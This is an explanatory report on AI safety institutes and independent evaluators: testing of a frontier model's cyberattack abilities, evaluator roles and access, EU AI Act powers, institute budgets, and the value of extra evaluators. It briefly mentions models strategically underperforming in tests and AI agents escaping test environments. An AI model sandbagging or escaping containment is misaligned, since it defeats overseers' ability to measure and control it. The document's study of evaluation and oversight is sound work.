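# National AI Safety Institutes and Independent Model Evaluators: Their Growth, Coordination and Accreditation

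## What safety institutes and independent evaluators do

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI, mainly frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time). The UK and the US announced the first institutes in November 2023, and other governments followed. A smaller group of independent evaluators does similar work outside both government and the AI companies. Both mainly carry out model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold.

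Developers also test their own models and know them best, but *AI Safety Institutes* (2024), an early article on the OECD's AI policy site, gave three reasons for public bodies to test them too. Nobody can reliably predict how a model will respond to unfamiliar inputs, developers follow no common testing standard, and some tests involve national security material that only an authorised government body may handle.

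Anyone who funds, runs or relies on this work needs to know how many evaluators are useful, how they should share the work, and how to tell which of them to trust. The answers depend heavily on what a single evaluation can establish.

### One evaluation in detail

On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too powerful for general release. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had early access. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, summarises the testers' question as whether the model was a real step change in what AI can do in a cyberattack and, if so, where the risk lay.

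To find out, the testers had to give the model instructions, connect it to a practice network and let it work for a long time. Their published method did not require them to see the model's inner workings.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the two kinds of test the institute used. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025; Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Each challenge isolates one skill, but a real intrusion links dozens of steps across many machines, so the institute had also built a range, a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20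 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. UK AISI had tracked cyber capabilities since 2023, so it could compare the result with those of earlier models, which provided a large part of the test's value.

The simulated network had no active defenders and few of the defensive tools that companies commonly use, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. UK AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The testers had also told the model to attack, so the result does not show whether it would do so without being told.

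Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If the attempts were independent, three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65% (the exact 95% confidence interval). The model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, the small units of text a model reads and writes, so an attacker with more money or patience might get further.

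The finding was also soon out of date. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May the institute tested a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Chance alone could explain the increase from three to six. The result on the second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates the control systems of an industrial plant, is harder to attribute to chance. The earlier version had never completed it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

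### Five roles

People use the words "evaluator" and "auditor" loosely, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers usable definitions. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. Verification means confirming a particular claim, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit may do both. It compares a company's claims and practices with stated standards, relying on information the company does not publish.

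UK AISI's work on Mythos Preview was an evaluation in this sense. An auditor of Anthropic would also have asked how well the company protects the model against theft, how its staff use it before release, and who decides that a model is safe enough.

| Role | What it examines | Source of authority | Usual payer | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own testers | The company's models | Company management | The company | None beyond what management allows |
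| Government institute | Models from several developers | The government that created it | Taxpayers | Usually none |
| Independent evaluator | Models, sometimes safety practices | An agreement with the developer; none for tests of public products | Donors, governments or developers | None of its own |
| Auditor | A company's claims and practices | A contract, or a law that requires audits | Usually the audited company | Whatever the contract or law allows |
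| Accreditor | Evaluators and auditors | A government, or acceptance within the field | Unsettled for frontier AI | Can withdraw recognition from an evaluator |

A developer's own testers have the easiest access to its models, but their findings are the least credible. Brundage and colleagues argue that a close-knit team may fail to imagine how outsiders will use or abuse its product, and that a company that wants to release a product has a motive to narrow the safety team's questions or hurry its approval. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, developers told British MPs in 2026 that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that each company sets its own safety threshold and judges for itself whether it has met it.

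A government institute avoids that conflict of interest, though it may develop a milder one. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all technical bodies inside government, with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. It also records the criticism that the institutes' closeness to industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. UK AISI is a directorate of the UK's science and technology department. It is publicly funded, and the government announced a further £120 million for it in October 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

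There is some evidence that such testing changes what companies release. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-deployment tests in which UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found safety problems that developers fixed before launch. Their paper is advocacy as well as analysis, and several contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the demand for outside testing. Their examples are still the right kind of evidence, because they identify who found the problems and show that developers fixed them.

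Independent evaluators such as METR have no official standing. Anyone may test a product that is on sale, but access to an unreleased model requires the developer's consent. Brundage and colleagues write that this access is usually governed by a custom contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and that the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, sees far more but still needs the developer's invitation.

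Most of the system for auditing frontier AI companies has been proposed but not yet built. Under the proposal, private firms and non-profits would check companies' safety claims, roughly as accountants audit financial statements. As in financial auditing, the audited company normally pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods before moving to or from industry, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

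An accreditor decides whether an evaluator is competent and impartial enough for a defined kind of work. It does not test models itself. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that the field create an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, along with an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American non-profit that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation for poor work. It would have at most indirect power over AI developers. Laws can serve the same purpose by having a public authority license or designate independent verification organisations.

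### Levels of access

How much an evaluator can learn about a model depends on the access the developer grants. The most limited level is black-box access, in which the evaluator sends the model inputs, usually through an application programming interface (API), and studies the outputs. This is enough for many capability tests, but it matters which version of the model is tested. Developers usually train a model further to refuse dangerous requests, so an evaluator who tests only the finished product may learn more about its refusals than about its underlying abilities. *AI Safety Institutes* therefore treats access before and after that training as a separate matter from access to the model's internals.

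An evaluator with white-box access, meaning access to a model's internals, can examine its weights, the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour, and can watch or alter its internal state as it runs. This access becomes more necessary if models learn to hide what they can do. Brundage and colleagues expect more capable systems to be more likely to underperform strategically in tests, which is hard to distinguish from inability by looking at outputs alone.

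The deepest level of access is to company records and staff. Auditors cannot learn by querying a model whether a thief could copy its weights or whether managers overruled the safety team. They need governance records, details of how the company trains its models and allocates computing power, and interviews with employees. To protect developers' legitimate secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest one practice from other industries, in which only part of the audit team reads the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

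The same paper uses these differences to define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an audit's conclusion depends on trust. A level 1 audit, which the paper considers the peak of current practice, still relies heavily on what the company says. A level 2 audit requires more non-public information and examines the company as a whole, and the paper proposes this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

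### Voluntary access and legal powers

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill for access, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, an article that otherwise praises the institute's record. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that under this arrangement a company can withhold a new model until after release, keep an incident to itself, or proceed when the public assessment is worse than its own. The committee proposes a new regulator with power to delay or prohibit deployment. This regulator would be separate from UK AISI, which would continue to supply the technical evidence.

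The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, stands at the other end. Its powers form a ladder:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission may request documents and information, and the developer must supply them.
2. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or in order to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts for the task and request access through APIs or other technical means, including source code.
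3. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, it may fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The ceiling is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion that comes to €600 million.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access the European Commission can demand in the second step. The Commission may demand the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It may also require the developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot record what the testers do. When it appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contract between that expert and any AI provider over at least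 the previous 12 months.

On paper this is far more than any voluntary agreement secures, but the AI Office has so far used only the mildest of these powers, requests for information. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In early November the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. The right to demand information is of limited use when the authority does not yet know what to ask about, and Henna Virkkunen,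 the commissioner responsible, admitted that her staff had learned of some cases from the press, as ECO reported in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

It is also unsettled how early the AI Office's powers begin. According to the Commission's guidance, developers must notify it once they know they are building one of the most advanced models. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and Hardwareluxx, in *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, reports that specialists doubt whether the Act covers the escapes. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act can apply when a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market. If the specialists are right, much of the AI Office's authority starts at release, and UK AISI's voluntary access is most useful in the weeks before then.

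## How many there are and how the number grew

There were between two and twelve AI safety institutes in 2026, depending on what a body must do to qualify. Most published counts include both UK AISI and the EU AI Office, although their legal powers differ so much that counting them together needs some justification.

The UK's AI Safety Institute was the first. It began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023, and became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November. The US announced its own institute that same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. By October 2024, Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or a similar body, namely the UK, the US, Japan, the EU, Singapore, France and Canada. South Korea, Kenya, India and Australia bring the total to eleven.

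Many of the older figures in the table come from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a September 2024 briefing by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank. A dash means there is no confirmed figure.

| Body | Began | Host | Budget | Staff | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Nov 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £66m a year (2026) | Over 100 technical staff (2026) | None |
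| US CAISI | Announced Nov 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | $10m a year (fiscal 2024 to 2026) | About a dozen (2024) | None |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Feb 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | — | — | None |
| EU AI Office | May 2024 | European Commission | €46.5m to set up | — | Can demand information, evaluate, restrict and fine |
| Singapore Digital Trust Centre | June 2022; safety institute since 2024 | Info-communications Media Development Authority | S$50m to set up (2022) | — | None |
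| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Nov 2024 | Federal industry ministry | C$50m over five years | — | None |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | Nov 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | — | — | None |
| France, INESIA | Jan 2025 | Prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | — | Employed by member agencies | None |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced Jan 2025 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | — | — | None |
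| Australian AI Safety Institute | Announced Nov 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9m | — | None |
| Kenya | In the Network since Nov 2024 | — | — | — | — |

The figures in the budget column cover different periods and kinds of funding, so ranking the institutes by them would be misleading. The British figure is an annual budget, while Canada's C$50 million covers five years, or C$10 million a year. The EU's €46.5 million was start-up money that the Commission moved from existing budgets. Singapore's grant dates from 2022, two years before the centre took on the role of a safety institute, and CFG could not establish how much of it was left.

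Sources describe the British institute's budget differently. Araujo and colleagues put it at £100 million until 2030. CFG understood the same commitment as more than £100 million at the start, plus a promise to keep yearly funding at its 2024–25 level until 2030. The AI Security Institute itself reports a budget of £66 million per financial year. Mint's opinion piece *AI oversight* (September 2026) adds that the institute received £240 million in 2025, which would last between three and four years at that rate. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists a further £120 million, announced in October 2026, but does not say how many years it covers.

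### Bodies that fit the definition badly

CFG argued in 2024 that the EU AI Office is not an AI safety institute. The office was the only body in the comparison with regulatory powers, and it had the broadest remit. It had grown out of existing parts of the Commission, which designed it to enforce the AI Act and only later gave it the duties of a safety institute. CFG also thought the office had been slow to hire. More than 104 days after its launch, it had neither a head for its AI safety unit nor a chief scientist, whereas the American institute had appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, as head of AI safety within 74 days.

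Araujo and colleagues agreed that the office was a different kind of institution, but they noted that it has an AI safety unit, treats evaluations of general-purpose models as a core activity and represents the EU at meetings of the institutes. Slow hiring is a reason to doubt how well the office works, but it doesn't change what kind of body it is. The office grew out of an older organisation, but so did Singapore's institute. The serious objection is that the office has regulatory powers. This matters if the count is meant to compare voluntary arrangements, but much less if it is meant to show how many public authorities can test a frontier model. For the second purpose, the office should be counted, although so far it has publicly used only its power to request information.

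France poses a different counting problem because its national institute is made up of four existing organisations. In 2024 both CFG and Araujo and colleagues listed a French AI Evaluation Center, run by the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory LNE. In January 2025 the French government announced INESIA, a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, which coordinates Inria, LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and PEReN, a state unit of data scientists who study digital platforms. INESIA is not a separate legal entity, and its testers remain employees of the four members, so a count based on budgets or payrolls would miss it and a count of teams might include it four times. Counting it once makes most sense, because the French government can call on it for an evaluation and it represents France in the Network. However, the EU AI Office also covers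 France, so the two overlap in a way that the British and Japanese institutes do not.

Membership of the Network is not a reliable guide to which countries have an institute. India announced one in January 2025, built on a hub-and-spoke model in which universities and other research organisations do much of the work, but it was not among the ten members that the Network listed in December 2025. Two months later, the Network was preparing for the AI summit that India was about to host, according to a notice from the AI Security Institute. A government can also join when it only intends to set up an institute, and Australia was a member for about a year before it announced one.

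China has no obvious single counterpart. In 2024 a Chinese AI Safety Network brought together several organisations working on the subject, but Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement and almost no published information about it. It had a website in English but none in Chinese, and they could not tell whether the projects listed there were the network's own or work its participants would have done anyway. In February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and state-linked research bodies launched a better candidate, the China AI Safety and Development Association. It represents China in discussions with foreign institutes but does not itself employ a government testing team, so it meets the definition only if its members' work counts as its own. Including it gives the upper figure of twelve.

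A stricter count would include only the British, American and Japanese institutes, which Araujo and colleagues called the "first wave". They did not rule out including the Canadian and Singaporean institutes, but too little was public about either in 2024 to tell whether they belonged.

### From Seoul to San Diego

The institutes began to organise themselves at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The aim, as CFG quotes it, was "to promote the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI". Each signatory remained free to decide what its institute should do, and several did not yet have one.

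The Network started work in November 2024, at a meeting that the US government convened in San Francisco. Its official list had ten members, down from the eleven that signed in Seoul, because Kenya had joined and Germany and Italy, which the EU AI Office also covers, had dropped out. This change may explain why *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) gives the Network eleven members, the Seoul number, but includes Kenya among them.

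The same ten members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a major AI research conference. They renamed the group from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's evolving priorities and the need for the science of evaluation to keep up with the technology. Those reasons account for the added words but don't explain why "safety" was dropped. The new name has the practical advantage of no longer implying that every member is an institute, which was never quite true.

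Membership did not grow in the Network's first year. More governments became interested in testing AI during that time, including India and Australia, but they either stayed outside the Network or already belonged to it.

### New names and old tasks

By the time of the San Diego meeting, the two largest institutes had already removed "safety" from their own names. The UK's was the first to change, becoming the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on freedom of speech or bias. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, objected particularly to the exclusion of bias because biased systems were already harming people.

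The institute's listed research areas suggest that the critics were right about bias, but that the change otherwise went less far than the name implies. Bias is not on the list. Cyber misuse is, but so are alignment (whether systems behave as their developers intend) and control (how people can oversee systems that do not). Both are safety topics in the sense the field used before 2025.

The American change was more openly political. In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a draft plan that would have kept the word "safety" and most of the institute's duties. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used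 under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

Observers disagreed about how much the rebrand mattered. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* emphasised the removal of "safety" from the name, but also reported that Lutnick had indicated safety concerns would not disappear. FedScoop saw a shift towards rapid AI development but thought the body's main role was largely unchanged. According to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. An advocacy group that wants the centre to survive has good reason to describe the change this way even if it has private doubts.

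The list of tasks supports both readings. CAISI kept the job of testing models, with the emphasis on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also received work that has little to do with safety: comparing American AI with that of rival countries, looking for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems, and defending American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. A government that wanted only to stop safety testing would not have needed such a list. The last task could make cooperation within the Network awkward, because another member regulates the European market.

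By November 2026 the American body had changed its name again, from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, very probably because of an order from President Trump. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that, after a White House lunch with technology executives in September, he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the six tasks of June 2025 in the same order and almost the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI". Most of the literature still uses the name CAISI.

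### Nominal and working capacity

The more important changes at CAISI have been in funding, leadership and influence. Its regular appropriation has stayed at $10 million for three consecutive fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (July 2026), while the models it tests have become far more capable.

UK AISI's budget is about 8.6 times CAISI's appropriation, or 5.7 times CAISI's total 2026 resources if a federal loan is included. UK AISI has £66 million, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. CAISI has an appropriation of about $10 million, and a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, raised its 2026 resources to about $15 million. The loan explains the difference between two published comparisons. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report,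 puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Neither ratio includes UK AISI's priority access to public computing facilities, which the institute values at more than £1.5 billion. CAISI may have comparable help from other agencies, so the true gap could be wider or narrower than these ratios.

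CAISI's $15 million would pay for about 43 technical employees if it spent nothing on computing power or outside contracts. That figure assumes each employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, as the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants CAISI to have more money, did in May 2026. IFP estimated that CAISI would need $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and produce basic standards, and $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it.

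These estimates depend on IFP's guesses about team sizes, but they look modest next to British spending. IFP calculates that CAISI would receive $850 million a year if the US spent the same share of its government budget on this work as the UK does. That comparison exaggerates the need, since testing a model does not cost more in a larger country, but it does show that the American budget is the result of a political choice and not a lack of money.

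Officials in Washington largely agree that CAISI needs more resources. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI needs resources to recruit people who could easily earn more in the private sector. A House bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, has said that CAISI needs closer to $100 million, and he proposed that amount in an amendment that he later withdrew. Transformer attributes the bill's lower figure to a procedural limit on how much funding such legislation can add.

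CAISI has had unstable leadership as well as money problems. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, announced his resignation after three months (MeriTalk, *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*), and the head of NIST took over as acting director. CAISI still had no permanent director in November. That month, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will let politics influence technical findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

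UK AISI has been steadier. It had more than 100 technical staff by mid-2026, and Transformer put its total staff at more than three times CAISI's. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) called the institute's testing team the largest of any government-backed AI body. The claim comes from the government that runs the institute, but no published figure from another country contradicts it.

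Output is a better guide to working capacity than staff numbers, but the available figures use different units. UK AISI's parent department, DSIT, reports in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. CAISI's higher count does not show that it does more work with fewer resources, because one model can undergo several evaluations, and an evaluation can range from a standard set of questions to weeks of work by specialists.

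Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. This probably understates CAISI's contribution, because its agreements allow tests in classified settings, whose results a company could not publish. Brundage and colleagues also credit both institutes with finding flaws that developers later fixed. There is stronger evidence of a gap in influence. Transformer reports that CAISI played only a peripheral part in the administration's decision to impose export controls on Mythos and Fable, even though it seems to have tested the model days earlier.

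Much less is known about the other institutes. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average budget of the newer ones at $10 million and their staff at a few dozen, but give no breakdown by country. An institute of that size can contribute specialists and knowledge of local languages to a joint test, but it would struggle to repeat UK AISI's work on Mythos Preview, which used purpose-built networks and three years of earlier results.

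### Independent evaluators and assurance firms

Counting evaluators outside government is harder still, because anyone can set up as one. The organisations that developers and governments mention most often are all recent:

- METR began in 2022 as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit, and became independent in December 2023. It measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own.
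- SecureBio, founded in 2022, works on biological risks and tests whether models could help someone make a dangerous pathogen.
- Apollo Research started in London in 2023 and specialises in whether models deceive the people who use or test them.
- Transluce, a non-profit launched in October 2024, builds tools that let outsiders examine how models behave and why.
- Goodfire, a company founded in 2024, studies the internal workings of models.

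Goodfire is the one entry that may not belong, because it mainly develops and sells methods for understanding and changing what happens inside a model. An evaluator may use such methods, and Goodfire can act as an evaluator itself, but its business of improving developers' models puts it in a different position from a firm that only assesses them. Several independent evaluators also belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, an association that promotes common conditions for outside tests. Its membership is not a complete count of the field either, since an evaluator can work for years without joining.

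These organisations have at most a few years' more experience than the government institutes, and they compete with both those institutes and the developers for the same people. IFP's cost model assumes six to ten technical employees for every support employee. IFP considers this ratio typical of both METR and UK AISI, neither of which resembles a traditional inspectorate or accountancy firm.

The market for AI assurance looks enormous compared with this handful. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that a 2024 UK government study found 524 firms selling AI assurance in Britain alone. These firms employed more than 12,500 people and added about £1 billion to the economy. If those figures are right, there is no shortage of evaluators, and governments could hire them.

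Only 84 of the 524 firms, or 16%, specialised in AI assurance. The study counted any firm that supplied assurance goods or services, so a consultancy or software company that mainly did other work could qualify. Market forecasts also show how loosely the category is defined. The UK government expects its domestic market to exceed £6.5 billion by 2035, while one private study expects the global market to grow almost 170-fold, from $1.63 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. The private forecast is of little use for estimating how many people can test a model.

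Even the specialised firms mostly have different customers. A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications may need to show that the system treats applicants fairly, protects their data and complies with the law. Its auditor studies that system, its data and the people it affects. Other firms help clients obtain certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that this standard covers an organisation's procedures and documents, not how its AI systems behave. A firm could therefore certify a developer without running its model.

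Moving from that work to frontier models is difficult. The tests require skills that few auditors have, such as building a simulated company network or judging whether instructions for growing a virus would work, and some of the relevant knowledge is secret. Developers choose who can test an unreleased model, which favours evaluators they already know. There are also few customers, since only a few companies build frontier models, while thousands of organisations use AI in ways that someone might pay to have checked.

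Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a 2022 survey in which only 37% of self-identified practitioners of algorithmic auditing had ever taken part in an audit. The survey is old for this field, and many respondents may have been researchers or advocates. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also run an auditing organisation, Eticas, and have an interest in showing that skilled auditors are scarce. Even so, their distinction between evaluating frontier models and auditing systems already in use holds. They criticise the safety institutes for concentrating on the first and ignoring the second, while the assurance market specialises in the second.

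### Who has tested an unreleased model

A much narrower count includes only bodies with a documented test of an unreleased frontier model in 2025 or 2026. Two government institutes clearly qualify. UK AISI had early access to Mythos Preview. CAISI had tested models that were still unreleased in May 2026, when it announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The evidence for CAISI's tests is its own statement, which does not name the models.

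At least four organisations outside government qualify. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, which described the company's tests of the model in August 2025, includes results from METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. That makes six evaluators in all, compared with the eleven entries in the table of public bodies and the 524 British assurance firms.

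Six is a minimum, because contracts keep some tests confidential and developers do not always name everyone who helped them before a release. Some of the other nine public bodies in the table may have tested an unreleased model without announcing it. The EU AI Office has had the power to demand access since August 2026, but whether it can use that power before a model's release is unsettled.

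## What one more evaluator adds and what it costs

The six evaluators that have demonstrably tested unreleased models could each examine something different, or they could repeat one another's tests. Examining different things increases coverage, the share of relevant models, risks, languages and uses that at least one evaluator examines. Repeating a test to see whether the first result holds is called replication.

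How closely a second evaluator should follow the first depends on the kind of error it is looking for. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, distinguishes confirmatory assessments from robustness assessments. In a confirmatory assessment, an outsider examines how the developer ran its own tests and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. This can expose a careless test or an overconfident interpretation of the results. A robustness assessment uses independent methods, so it can also find problems that the developer's method could not.

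### An illustrative calculation

Suppose each evaluator has a 30% chance of finding any given flaw in a model. The numbers in this example are invented. If the evaluators succeed or fail independently, the chance that all *n* of them miss the flaw is 0.7^n, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7^n. That is 30% for one evaluator and 83% for five.

Now suppose that the evaluators all use the same tools, and that those tools cannot detect 40% of flaws. Each evaluator still finds 30% of all flaws, or half of the 60% that the tools can detect. Together, *n* evaluators find 0.6 × (1 − 0.5^n) of the flaws. Five evaluators find 58%, and adding more cannot raise the total above 60%.

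| Evaluators | Flaws found, independent evaluators | Flaws found, shared tools | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% | 10% |
| 4 | 76% | 56% | 19% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% | 23% |
| 10 | 97% | 60% | 40% |

The last column assumes that each evaluator has an independent 5% chance of reporting a problem that does not exist. The fifth evaluator raises the chance of detection by 7 percentage points if it is independent, but by only 2 if it shares the others' tools. In both cases, it also raises the chance of a false alarm by about 4 points.

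A new evaluator adds much more if its tools differ from those already in use. If five evaluators share the same blind spot, a sixth with the same tools adds less than 1 point, while a sixth that finds 30% of what the others missed adds almost 13.

It is hard to tell from the evaluators' findings which case applies. One evaluator finds 30% of flaws either way, and comparing two evaluators' findings can still give the wrong total. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two catches by multiplying the sizes of the catches and dividing by the number of animals that appear in both. If a model had 100 flaws, two independent evaluators would find 30 each, with about 9 in common, and the same method would correctly give 30 × 30 ÷ 9 = 100. Two evaluators with the same tools would have 15 in common, and the estimate would be 60, because it misses the 40 flaws that neither can see.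 Those flaws are found only when someone uses a different method or something goes wrong after release.

Some blind spots probably affect every evaluator. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results reveal much outside the specific settings of a test. Additional laboratory tests would not catch a flaw that appears only in ordinary use.

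### Coverage against replication

Suppose next that flaws are equally likely to fall into any of five risk areas. Five independent evaluators examining the same area find 83% of its flaws, but only 17% of all flaws. Five evaluators assigned one to each area together find 30% of all flaws. If the evaluators share a blind spot, five in the same area find only 12% of all flaws, while five in separate areas still find 30%.

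Some risk areas matter more than others, so a second evaluator in one area may still be worth more than a first evaluator in another. A second independent evaluator finds another 21% of an area's flaws, because it catches 30% of the 70% that the first one missed. A first evaluator in an untested area would find 30%. Adding a second evaluator is therefore better only if flaws in the area already tested are more than about 1.4 times as numerous or as harmful (0.30 ÷ 0.21). If the two evaluators share tools, the second finds only another 15% and the ratio rises to 2. A risk of mass casualties could easily exceed either threshold.

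Replication also helps show whether an alarm is genuine. Suppose 10% of models have a certain dangerous flaw. With the detection and false-alarm rates above, the probability that the flaw is real after a single alarm is 40%, which is a weak basis for delaying a release. A second evaluator has an easier job than the first because it knows where to look. If it reproduces a real flaw 90% of the time and mistakenly confirms a false one 5% of the time, a successful repeat raises the probability to 92%, and a failed repeat lowers it to 7%.

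Replication adds less confidence to a clean result, especially when methods overlap. Five clean reports reduce the 10% suspicion to about 2% if the evaluators are independent, but only to about 6% if they share the blind spot. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains why clean results from capability tests are weaker evidence. Completing a task proves that a model can do at least that much, but a model that fails might still have succeeded with a better prompt, a better tool or more time.

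A clear demonstration, such as a model completely taking over a practice network, needs little replication to establish that the capability exists. A second evaluator is more useful when the finding depends on a judgement, such as whether a model meant to deceive, or when a developer wants to rely on the first evaluator having found nothing. If the first evaluator found nothing, the second should use different methods.

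### The monoculture claim

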